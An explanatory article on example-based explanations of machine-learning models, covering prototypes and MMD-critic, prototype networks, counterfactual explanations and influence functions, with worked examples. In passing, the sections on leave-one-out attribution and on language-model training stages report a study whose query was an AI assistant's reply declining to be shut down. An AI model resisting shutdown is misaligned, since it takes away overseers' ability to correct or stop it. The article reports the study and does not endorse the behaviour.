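# Example-based explanations, influence functions and training-data attribution

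## What does it mean to explain a model by pointing to examples?

Example-based explanations use data points to explain a machine-learning model. These may be typical cases from the data, an altered case that the model would have judged differently, or the training examples that most influenced a prediction. Most explanations of a model instead give weights to the features of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the fields of a loan application. If a bank's model turns down a loan, a feature-based explanation might put most of the weight on the applicant's income. An example-based explanation might present the same application with a slightly higher salary, which the model accepts, or the file of a past borrower whose default pushed the model towards refusal during training.

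Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, argue that example-based explanations suit people, who use examples in everyday life to understand something or make a case for it. They cite user studies in which examples explained better than several other formats. They also concede that examples can be misread. Someone who sees two red, round objects may conclude that the colour mattered, when the model responded to the shape.

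### Models, losses and slopes

A model here is a function that turns an input into a prediction, and its parameters are the function's adjustable numbers. A straight line fitted to data points has two parameters, while a large language model has billions. The training set is the examples the model learns from, and the loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. Training adjusts the parameters until the average loss over the training set is low.

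The smallest useful case adapts an illustration from *Influential Instances*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Suppose that five people earn 20, 30, 30, 40 and 80 thousand euros a year, and that a model with a single parameter must guess the same income for everybody. If the loss is the squared error, the average loss for each possible guess traces this curve:

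```
average loss
 840 |  *                                       *
 740 |
 640 |       *                             *
 540 |            *                   *
 440 |                 *    *    *
     +--+----+----+----+----+----+----+----+----+--
        20   25   30   35   40   45   50   55   60
              the one parameter: the guess
```

The loss curve is lowest at 40, the mean of the five incomes, so training ends there. The gradient is the slope of the curve. At a guess of 50 it is 20, so a small increase in the guess raises the loss by about 20 times as much. At 40 it is zero. The Hessian measures how sharply the curve bends, which is the rate at which the slope changes, and here it is 2 everywhere. With more parameters, the gradient becomes a list with one slope for each parameter. The Hessian becomes a square table with an entry for every pair of parameters, because the bend depends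 on the direction of movement. The bend matters because it affects how far a training example's pull moves the parameters. The same pull moves them a long way where the curve bends little and hardly at all where it bends sharply.

The loss function of a deep neural network is not convex. Many different parameter settings can fit the data about equally well, and training usually stops before it reaches even a local minimum.

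### Description and responsibility

Textbooks and catalogues tend to group quite different techniques under the heading of examples. The Alan Turing Institute's *Instance-Based Methods*, a catalogue page, lists counterfactuals, influence analysis and prototypes side by side. *Methods Overview*, another chapter of Molnar's book, now puts the three in separate parts. The separation makes sense because they answer two largely unrelated questions.

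Some example-based explanations describe the data or the model as it stands. A prototype is a data point that represents its class or the whole dataset, and according to Poché and colleagues, most methods select prototypes without using the model. A counterfactual example is an input similar to the one being explained for which the model gives a different answer. It helps locate the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes. Neither kind of example explains how training produced the model.

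The other question is which training examples are responsible for what the model does. An influential instance is a training example whose removal would noticeably change the trained model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this question into modern machine learning. Koh and Liang observed that earlier explanations dealt with how a fixed model reached a prediction, whereas they wanted to explain where the model came from. This requires treating the model as a product of its data, since the same training procedure produces a different model from a different training set. Koh and Liang therefore also speak of a counterfactual, but unlike a counterfactual example, theirs changes the training set rather than the input.

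The two questions have different answers even for the five incomes. The most typical income is 30, and leaving out one of the people who earn it moves the model's guess only from 40 to 42.5. Leaving out the person who earns 80, the least typical income, moves it to 30. The person who earns 40 matches the guess exactly but has no influence on it, since the mean of the other four incomes is also 40.

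In real models too, how closely a training example resembles a test case is a poor guide to its influence. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten ones from sevens and asked which training images had helped or hurt its recognition of a particular seven. Many of the harmful images were also sevens. The model treated them as so unlike the test image that training on them made it less confident of the right answer, an effect that comparing raw pixels missed. A similar caution applies to text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a system that searches trillions of words and word fragments of training data, in real time, for passages that a language model's output repeats verbatim. A match shows that the passage was in the training data, but not whether the model would have written something else without it. If a sentence occurs in ten thousand documents, the model's use of it may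 depend very little on any one of them.

### Leaving one example out

Training-data attribution methods score training examples by how much they contributed to a given model behaviour, called the query. The query can be a single classification, the loss on a whole test set, or a passage of generated text. One query in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) is a reply in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down. Most work scores individual training examples, but a method can also score single tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes), groups of examples or entire datasets (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Data Attribution*).

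To say that an example contributed is to make a claim about what would have happened without it, and the direct way to check such a claim is leave-one-out retraining. One trains the model on everything, trains it again without the example, and compares the two models on the query. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, define the result as a difference of losses:

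$$\text{influence of example } i = L(\text{query};\ \theta_{-i}) - L(\text{query};\ \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters after training on all the data, and $\theta_{-i}$ is the parameters after training without example $i$. An example is called a proponent if it helps on the query, meaning that the loss rises without it, and an opponent if the loss falls without it. Suppose the query is a sixth person, who earns 30. The full model predicts 40, for a loss of 100. Without the person who earns 80, the model predicts 30 and the loss falls to 0, so that person is an opponent with an influence of −100. Without the person who earns 20, it predicts 45 and the loss rises to 225, so that person is a proponent with an influence of +125.

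The definition works for any kind of model and needs no theory, and *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that researchers often treat it as the ground truth for judging faster methods. But scoring every one of $n$ examples takes $n+1$ rounds of training. This is feasible for the 222 penguins that *Influential Instances* uses to demonstrate the idea, but by the same chapter's calculation, it would take almost three years for a model that trains in a day on a thousand examples. It is infeasible for a large language model, whose training set contains millions of documents or more and whose developers can barely afford to train it once.

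Randomness in training also makes the effect of removing one example hard to measure. Training a neural network usually starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models. The effect of one missing example is often small beside that variation, and the only way to isolate it is to train many times with and without the example and average the results. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, halving the error of the estimate takes four times as many models. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on more efficient attribution methods, reports a test on GPT2-small, a very small language model by current standards, with 1,024 short training sequences. The test removed just 50 of them, one at a time. With 50 random starting points for the full model and for each removal, this took 2,550 rounds of training. Covering all 1,024 sequences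 in the same way would have taken more than 51,000.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) includes such averaging in its definition of an expected leave-one-out score. The noise also limits what can be concluded from a comparison, so *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns that a method may agree with retraining results and still be no better at finding the relevant documents.

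Leave-one-out retraining can also miss the influence of repeated information, and averaging does not fix this. If a training set contains the same fact in twenty documents, deleting any one of them may change nothing, so all twenty would score near zero even though the model would not know the fact without them. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples commonly act as a group, with a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. Leave-one-out retraining correctly measures the effect of removing a single example, but that is not always what someone looking for the source of a behaviour wants to know.

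### Measuring agreement

Since nobody can retrain for every example, researchers estimate the effects and check the estimates against retraining on a small sample. They usually report the agreement as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of estimated and measured effects follow a straight line. It is 1 when the pairs lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line, and around 0 when there is no linear relation. Spearman correlation compares only the rankings, so it is 1 whenever the estimated and measured effects put the examples in the same order.

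Pearson and Spearman correlations can disagree badly. Suppose that retraining finds effects of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 for five training examples, and that a method estimates them as 4, 3, 2, 1 and 100 respectively. The Pearson correlation is 0.999 because the largest effect dominates the calculation. The Spearman correlation is 0 because the method ranks the top example correctly but the other four in reverse order. Conversely, estimates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 for true effects of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a perfect Spearman correlation but a Pearson correlation of only about 0.7. Readers therefore need to know which correlation a paper reports and which examples it covers. A method can do well on a random sample and poorly among the few top-scoring examples that people look at.

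### From regression to language models

The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot greatly distort. If the highest earner of the five made 800 instead of 80, the mean income would jump from 40 to 184, while the median would stay at 30. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) defined this kind of sensitivity mathematically, essentially as the first derivative of an estimate with respect to the data.

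Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, showed how to calculate the effect of deleting each data point from a single regression on the full data, instead of running $n+1$ regressions. The calculation combines how badly the regression fits the point with how strongly the point's position lets it influence the fit. In Cook's example of employment figures for 1947 to 1962, the year 1956 stood out most as a misfit, but deleting 1951 changed the estimates far more. Cook remarked that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean conflict.

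Forty years passed before Koh and Liang applied influence functions to neural networks. An influence function uses a trained model's gradients and Hessian to estimate what leave-one-out retraining would find. Koh and Liang attributed the delay to the amount of computation second derivatives require and to the assumption of a smooth, convex loss. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark for finding the training examples that taught a language model a particular fact. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues computed influence estimates for language models of up to 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest model in earlier work with influence functions had 300 million.

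Attribution is more complicated for language models than for regression because language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller, more selective dataset, such as sample conversations or judgements about which of two answers people prefer. This turns the text predictor into an assistant. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that attribution could trace a safety failure to specific content in either stage, but lists as an open question how to apply it to a model whose stages use different losses. Grosse and colleagues confined their calculations to pretrained models. The assistant that declined to be shut down had also been fine-tuned, so their results could not have included a fine-tuning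 example, however much it had contributed to the reply.

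## What do prototypes and counterfactual examples show about a model?

A few typical examples can give a fair impression of a large dataset, but someone has to choose them, and readers don't see what was left out. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) addresses both problems with an algorithm called MMD-critic. It first picks prototypes that together resemble the whole dataset as closely as possible, then picks criticisms, which are data points that the prototypes represent badly.

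Kim, Khanna and Koyejo argue in their slides for showing criticisms because people over-generalise from typical cases. They ran the algorithm on photographs of two dog breeds from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The prototypes were ordinary portraits of the breeds. The criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes, which a viewer would not have expected from the portraits alone.

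### How MMD-critic chooses

The algorithm needs a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of any two data points. A typical kernel is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for points that are far apart. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses the kernel to measure how much two sets of points differ. For $n$ data points $x$ and $m$ prototypes $z$, its square is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j)\;-\;\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,z_j)\;+\;\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i,z_j)$$

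The first term is the average similarity among the data points, which does not depend on the prototypes. The second term lowers the total when the prototypes are close to much of the data. The third raises it when the prototypes resemble each other, so adding a near-duplicate of an existing prototype helps little.

Trying every possible set of prototypes would take far too long, so the search is greedy. It starts with no prototypes, tries each data point in turn and keeps the one that gives the lowest MMD². It then finds the best point to add to that one, and repeats this until it has as many prototypes as the user asked for.

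MMD-critic chooses criticisms using the witness function, which at any point is the average similarity to the data minus the average similarity to the prototypes. The function is positive where the prototypes under-represent the data and negative where they over-represent it. MMD-critic selects points where it is far from zero in either direction, excluding the prototypes. When the user wants several criticisms, an extra term favours a varied set.

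Suppose we choose a single prototype for the four points 0, 1, 2 and 10, using the kernel $k(a,b)=\exp(-(a-b)^2/2)$. Points 1 apart have a similarity of 0.607, points 2 apart have a similarity of 0.135, and 10 has almost no similarity to the others. The first term of MMD² is 0.419 and the last is 1 whichever point we choose, so only the middle term depends on the choice.

| Point | Total similarity to the four points | MMD² as the only prototype | Witness function once 1 is the prototype |
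|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.742 | 0.548 | −0.171 |
| 1 | 2.213 | 0.312 | −0.447 |
| 2 | 1.742 | 0.548 | −0.171 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 0.250 |

The prototype is 1 because it gives the lowest MMD². The criticism is 10 because, among the remaining points, the witness function is furthest from zero there.

Whether a point is a criticism depends partly on the number of prototypes, so a criticism is not necessarily an error or an anomaly. If the user asks for two prototypes instead of one, the greedy search adds 10, which was the criticism, because that lowers MMD² to 0.115, while adding 0 or 2 would lower it only to 0.233. The worst-represented points in the same data are now 0 and 2.

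Jitkrittum (2017), in journal-club slides on the paper, sets out conditions under which greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible score. One condition is that different data points have almost no similarity to each other. With four points, the kernel may not exceed 1/85 for any pair, and with a thousand points the limit is about one in a billion. The four points above break this condition easily, as would most data anyone would want to summarise. The guarantee does not apply in those cases, though the search may still work well.

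Kim, Khanna and Koyejo also ran a pilot study. In each question, participants saw six groups of one kind of animal, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and were asked which group a new photograph belonged to. Participants saw the groups presented in four ways.

| What participants saw of each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
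| A random selection of the same size | 55% | 1.31 |
| A large unselected set of images | 56% | 1.86 |

Only four people took part (three, according to the slides), and each answered 18 scored questions. With prototypes alone, the standard deviation of accuracy was 41 percentage points, so the advantage of adding criticisms could easily be chance. The gap between chosen and random examples is larger and more plausible, but Jitkrittum rightly lists the number of participants among the paper's open questions.

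The participants learned about a set of photographs, not about a model. MMD-critic does not need a model, and with a kernel that compares raw data, it finds prototypes of the data. The kernel can also use a model. For the dog photographs, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo described each image by 2,048 numbers that an image-recognition network had calculated, so "typical" meant typical by that network's measure. In their slides, they leave kernels based on the model under study to future work.

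### Networks that decide by comparison

Prototype networks put the prototypes inside the model. The best-known is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018) and trained to tell 200 species of bird apart. They wanted it to work as a birdwatcher might, by noticing that a bird's head looks like the head of a clay-coloured sparrow.

An ordinary image-recognition network first turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of between 128 and 512 numbers that summarises one patch of the image. Such lists make up the network's latent space, in which patches that the network treats alike lie close together. Every species has ten prototypes, and a prototype is simply another list of the same length. For each prototype, ProtoPNet finds the cell at the smallest distance $d$ and turns the distance into a similarity score:

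$$\text{similarity} = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is small, so the score is high when the distance is close to zero and falls towards zero as the distance grows. The network adds up the weighted scores for each species and predicts the species with the highest total. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the network scored the head at 6.5 against a prototype head of that species and the wing at 4.4 against a prototype wing.

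Training first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, drawing patches towards the prototypes of their own species and away from those of other species. It then moves each prototype onto the nearest patch from a training photograph of its species, so that people can view the prototype as a picture. Finally, it readjusts the weights in the sum. Chen and colleagues tested six underlying networks and found that adding prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points and raised it slightly for two older designs.

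The similarity scores have a clear advantage over explanations that researchers fit to a finished model, because the model computes its answer from these scores. But a person looking at the explanation sees two patches and a score, and has to guess what the patches have in common. The network measured the distance between two lists of numbers, and that distance may be small for reasons that can't be seen in the pictures.

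Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, used ordinary image compression to demonstrate the problem. They chose half of the 200 species at random and saved those species' training photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, which look almost the same as the originals. They trained three ProtoPNets on the mixture. The networks' accuracy was 80 to 82% on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45 to 50% on the original test photographs. The networks had learned to identify species by traces of compression. The explanations did not reveal this, since they still showed a piece of one bird beside a similar piece of another.

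Compressing a random half of the images during training brought accuracy back to between 75 and 78% on both kinds of photograph. It also made the similarity scores steadier, without fully solving the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that noise too faint for people to notice could make a network match a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach while still giving the correct answer. In two of the networks, they produced a mismatch of this kind for at least 93% of the test images they tried. Training the networks to resist the noise cut this to about a third, but lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The researchers do not dispute that prototypes are useful in general, but they worry most about fields such as medical imaging, where a flawed match is much harder to spot than a bird's head matched to a stomach.

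Baniecki and Biecek (2025) found in *Birds look like cars* that a newer bird classifier still reached 85.7% accuracy when its prototypes came from photographs of cars, compared to 87.2% when they came from photographs of birds. A prototype's picture can therefore be a poor guide to what makes the network accurate.

### What people get from prototypes

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested whether people could use explanations to tell good predictions from bad ones. They ran 19 online studies with 950 participants, covering ProtoPNet, a related model called ProtoTree that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, and two methods that highlight regions of the image. The participants were not bird experts, and the researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

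In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73% of the correct predictions, but also 54% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66% and 63%, so participants who saw its explanations believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones.

In a harder task, participants saw four candidate species for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to choose the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On photographs that the model had classified correctly, participants chose the right species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with GradCAM, which only highlights the parts of the image that contributed to the prediction. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so the low ProtoTree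 score was not due to people being unable to follow a decision tree.

Kim, Meister and colleagues also asked people how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the model's scores. For ProtoPNet, there was no significant agreement either. Hoffmann and colleagues had to construct unusual conditions to make the network's similarity scores differ from human judgments, but Kim, Meister and colleagues found this mismatch on ordinary test images.

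Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argued that HIVE's finely graded ratings are unreliable because people disagree about what each grade means. They also pointed out that HIVE drew rectangles around the matched patches, which can include parts of the bird that the network had not responded to, and that it hid the strength of each match. Their own study covered six prototype methods and three image datasets, outlined the active regions exactly, and asked people to choose the clearer of two prototypes. The criticism of the ratings is fair, and better outlines might well have raised HIVE's scores. The criticisms explain less well why people believed so many wrong predictions, which HIVE measured by comparing their judgements with the right answers.

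Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on prototype networks in *This looks like what?* and listed the mismatch between human and computed similarity as still unresolved. They also found no agreed way to decide how many prototypes a network should have. A small number is easier to take in, but a larger number tends to capture more meaningful parts. Of the papers reviewed, 42 dealt with images and only two with text.

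Newer prototypes seem easier to recognise. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) assign every location in an image to exactly one of 1,024 prototypes and use no more than 16 per image. They showed prototypes to 120 people and asked which of four regions in a new image each one matched. People chose correctly 69% of the time, compared with 60% and 53% for two earlier methods and 25% for guessing. This is encouraging, but the test is easier than HIVE's. Someone can recognise that a prototype stands for a wheel without being able to tell whether the model is right about the car. Looking at pictures also can't show how much a prediction depends on a part. Pardyl and colleagues measure this by removing the part's prototype and recalculating the prediction.

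Evidence from medicine suggests that a prototype can be recognizable without being useful. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, describes a study in which ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a prototype network's predictions, and finally with its explanations too. With the explanations, the clinicians felt surer of their estimates, but their trust in the model and reliance on it hardly changed. Some performed worse after seeing the explanations. A prototype can respond to the region it highlights without affecting the prediction, or the reverse, and according to the survey, no study in the field has tested for both.

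The format of an explanation also matters. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises an experiment by Prinster and colleagues (2024) with radiologists. Those who saw explanations based on features of the particular image were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice than those who saw prototypes. The radiologists were largely unaware that the type of explanation had affected them.

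### The nearest input with a different answer

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual examples as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. A rejected applicant does not need to understand the model to learn what would have led to a loan. They wrote the search as an optimisation problem:

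$$\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the altered one, $f(x')$ is the model's prediction for it and $y'$ is the prediction the applicant wants. The squared term penalises a prediction that misses the target, and $d$ penalises large changes. The weight $\lambda$ balances them, and the search increases it until the prediction is close enough to the target. The distance $d$ is the sum of the changes in each feature, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data, which puts income and late payments on a common scale.

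Suppose that a bank's model works out the probability of approval as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = -3 + 0.05 \times \text{income in thousands} - \text{late payments}$$

An applicant with an income of 50 thousand and one late payment has $s=-1.5$ and a probability of 0.18. The bank approves at a probability of 0.5, where $s=0$. The applicant would reach that threshold with an income of 80 thousand and the late payment still on file, or with an income of 60 thousand and a clean record. Both counterfactual examples are valid, but removing the late payment is part of the remedy only in the second.

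Which change the formula selects depends on how much other people's incomes and late payments vary. If incomes typically vary by 10 thousand and late payments by one, the change to 80 thousand has a distance of 3 and the combined change has a distance of 2, so the formula selects the combined change. If incomes typically vary by 40 thousand instead, the distances are 0.75 and 1.25, and the formula selects the change to 80 thousand, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

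The two examples are less contradictory than they look, because both are points on the same decision boundary. Comparing them shows that, in this model, one fewer late payment has the same effect as 20 thousand more in income. That trade-off is the same for every applicant because the model is so simple. A neural network's boundary can bend, so two counterfactual examples near one applicant may reveal little about how it weighs the same features for another.

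Dandl, Molnar, Binder and Bischl (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, avoided settling the balance in advance. Their method pursues four objectives separately:

- the prediction should be as close as possible to the desired outcome;
- the altered input should be close to the original;
- few features should change;
- the altered input should lie close to real data points, so that it is a plausible case.

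The result is a set of candidates in which no candidate beats another on every count. Dandl and colleagues measure distance by dividing each change by the feature's full range and averaging the results across all features. If incomes in the bank's data span 100 thousand and late payments run from 0 to 10, three candidates for the same applicant compare as follows.

| Candidate | Shortfall from 0.5 | Distance | Features changed |
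|---|---|---|---|
| Income 80, one late payment | 0 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Income 60, no late payments | 0 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Income 50, no late payments | 0.12 | 0.05 | 1 |

Each candidate has an advantage, even the last, which changes the least but fails to win approval. The remaining objective, plausibility, could decide between them. If the bank has hardly any customers who earn 80 thousand and have paid late, the candidate with that combination will score badly on plausibility. The applicant or their adviser still has to choose, and the table doesn't show whether a raise or a corrected credit record is achievable.

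### Do counterfactual examples help, and can they mislead?

Most methods look for the smallest change, on the assumption that people find it the most helpful. People do not make counterfactual examples that way themselves. The researchers behind *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) had people edit images that a model had misclassified and compared the results with those of automatic methods. People made larger, more meaningful edits, which brought the image closer to the prototypes of the other class. (The researchers found those prototypes with MMD-critic.)

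However, people do not necessarily learn best from the kind of examples they produce. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) gave novices counterfactual examples as feedback while they worked out the rules of a game. Players benefited more from the closest counterfactual examples than from ones restricted to plausible cases. The edited images and the game differ too much to settle the matter, but they suggest that the best kind of example depends on the task.

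Van der Waa and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, gave people advice on managing diabetes, along with rule-based or example-based explanations that contrasted the advice with an alternative. Both kinds of explanation persuaded people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their decisions compared with no explanation. HIVE found that people also tended to believe wrong predictions about pictures of birds.

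A developer can exploit that trust. Many search methods start from the original application and repeatedly adjust it to improve the objective. This is harmless in the bank's simple model, but in a neural network the search can stop at many different points, and a slightly different start may lead to a very different result. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack and colleagues trained models to exploit this sensitivity. An auditor comparing two groups of applicants would have found that both needed similar changes. But after a small alteration to their data, members of the favoured group received counterfactual examples that were up to 20 times less demanding.

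The manipulation worked against four methods: that of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell; a variant of it that changes fewer features; a method guided by prototypes; and DiCE, which generates several varied examples at once. Slack and colleagues studied neural networks and left decision trees and rule lists for later work. Even so, an auditor cannot treat a fair-looking set of counterfactual examples as proof that the model is fair, because each example may be accurate about the model's answer at one point and still mislead about nearby points.

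### Changing the input or changing the training data

An honest counterfactual example says something definite about the model: this input gets one answer and that input gets another. Training-data attribution also compares two answers, but it varies something else. With $f_\theta$ as the model trained on all the data and $f_{\theta_{-i}}$ as the one trained without example $i$, the comparisons are:

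$$\text{counterfactual example: } f_{\theta}(x) \text{ and } f_{\theta}(x') \qquad\qquad \text{attribution: } f_{\theta}(x) \text{ and } f_{\theta_{-i}}(x)$$

Unlike a counterfactual example, which changes the application but not the model, attribution keeps the application fixed and changes the training data, and therefore the model. Suppose the bank retrains the model without one past borrower who paid late and then defaulted, and the penalty for each late payment falls from 1 to 0.8 while the rest of the formula stays the same. The same application, with an income of 50 thousand and one late payment, now scores 0.21 instead of 0.18. An influence function would estimate that difference without retraining the model.

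That borrower could not have been identified from any number of counterfactual examples, because different training sets can produce the same model. The five incomes in the earlier example, 20, 30, 30, 40 and 80 thousand, lead to a guess of 40 thousand, and so do five incomes of 40 thousand. The two models always make the same guess, but removing one person from the first training set can change it by 10 thousand, while removing anyone from the second leaves it unchanged.

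Prototypes come from the data, but a point's selection as a prototype or criticism doesn't show how much it affects a model's predictions. Given the points 0, 1, 2 and 10, MMD-critic selects 1 as the prototype and 10 as the criticism before anyone has trained a model. If the model then predicts the mean, its prediction is 3.25, and removing 10 lowers it to 1, a much larger shift than removing any other point would cause. If the model predicts the median, its prediction is 1.5, and removing any one of the four points shifts it by 0.5.

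With a prototype network, it is even easier to overestimate how much training on the displayed photograph affected the answer, because the network uses a piece of that photograph in its decision. But all the training photographs helped to shape the prototype before it moved onto the nearest patch. Chen and colleagues prove that a small enough move leaves the network's confident correct answers unchanged. Without that photograph, the prototype might have settled on a similar patch from another one, and the network might have given the same answer. Checking this would require retraining the network without the photograph.

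## How does an influence function estimate the effect of removing a training example?

Cook's calculation gives the exact effect of deleting a data point from a linear regression. Most other models have no equivalent, so an influence function estimates the effect instead. A regression on three points is small enough to compare the exact effect with the estimate by hand.

### Deleting a point from a regression

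Fitting the model $y=\theta x$ to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6) by least squares gives $\theta = \sum xy / \sum x^2 = 23/14$, or about 1.643. Without (3, 6), the other two points lie exactly on the line $y=x$, so $\theta$ drops to 1.

Statisticians call the difference DFBETA:

$$\text{DFBETA}_i=\theta-\theta_{-i}$$

For (3, 6) it is 0.643. A model with several coefficients has a DFBETA for every combination of coefficient and data point. In an example from the University of Virginia Library's *Detecting Influential Points in Regression with DFBETA(S)*, typing 1 instead of 10 for one of twenty people changes the slope of the fitted line from positive to negative. The size of a DFBETA depends on the units of measurement, so analysts often divide it by the coefficient's standard error and call the result DFBETAS. A common rule is to look more closely at any point whose DFBETAS has an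 absolute value above $2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.2 for 100 points and 0.063 for 1,000.

Cook's distance condenses the effect of deleting a point into one number, however many coefficients the model has:

$$D_i=\frac{\sum_j\big(\hat y_j-\hat y_j^{(-i)}\big)^2}{p\,s^2}$$

The numerator adds up the squared changes in the model's predictions for all the data points when point $i$ is missing. In the denominator, $p$ is the number of coefficients and $s^2$ is the estimated variance of the errors. The three points have distances of 0.02, 0.58 and 3.60.

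According to *Influential Instances*, both measures require retraining the model for each deleted point, but in linear regression Cook's shortcut needs only the original fit:

$$D_i=\frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}$$

Here $t_i$ is the point's residual (the actual value minus the prediction) divided by the residual's standard error. The point's leverage, $h_i$, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the point's own $y$ value affects its prediction. In the three-point model, leverage is $x_i^2/\sum x^2$, or 0.07, 0.29 and 0.64. If the 6 in (3, 6) became a 7, the prediction at that point would rise by 0.64. The model's error is larger at (2, 2) than at (3, 6), 1.29 against 1.07, but (3, 6) has far more effect on the line because its leverage is higher.

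The change in $\theta$ itself also has an exact formula. With $e_i$ as the residual,

$$\theta_{-i}-\theta=-\frac{x_i e_i}{\sum x^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-h_i}$$

For (3, 6), the first fraction is 0.230. Dividing it by $1-h_i=0.357$ gives 0.643, the same as refitting.

Such formulas exist because least squares has a closed-form solution. Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a class, has none, so software has to approach the best fit by repeatedly improving an estimate. The DFBETA values that the statistical software R reports for such models are therefore approximations, according to the University of Virginia Library.

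### Giving one example slightly more weight

Removing an example is a large step, from full weight to none. The influence function starts from a much smaller one. Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over the $n$ training examples, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise it. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and train again:

$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon}=\arg\min_\theta\;\big[R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)\big]$$

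At the new minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

This equation holds for every small $\epsilon$, so its left-hand side cannot change as $\epsilon$ changes. Differentiating it with respect to $\epsilon$ gives

$$\nabla^2R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=0$$

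At $\epsilon=0$ the last term vanishes and $\nabla^2R$ is the Hessian $H$ of the trained model. Solving for the derivative gives the influence of the example on the parameters:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient is the example's pull on the parameters, and $H^{-1}$ converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the loss has little curvature. Koh and Liang call the formula a classic result and credit *Residuals and Influence in Regression* by Cook and Weisberg (1982).

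Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average loss, so removing it corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$. The influence function assumes that the parameters go on moving at the same rate all the way there:

$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\approx\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

People usually want to know about a query rather than about the parameters. By the chain rule, the effect on the loss at a test point is the gradient of that loss multiplied by the movement of the parameters:

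$$\mathcal I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

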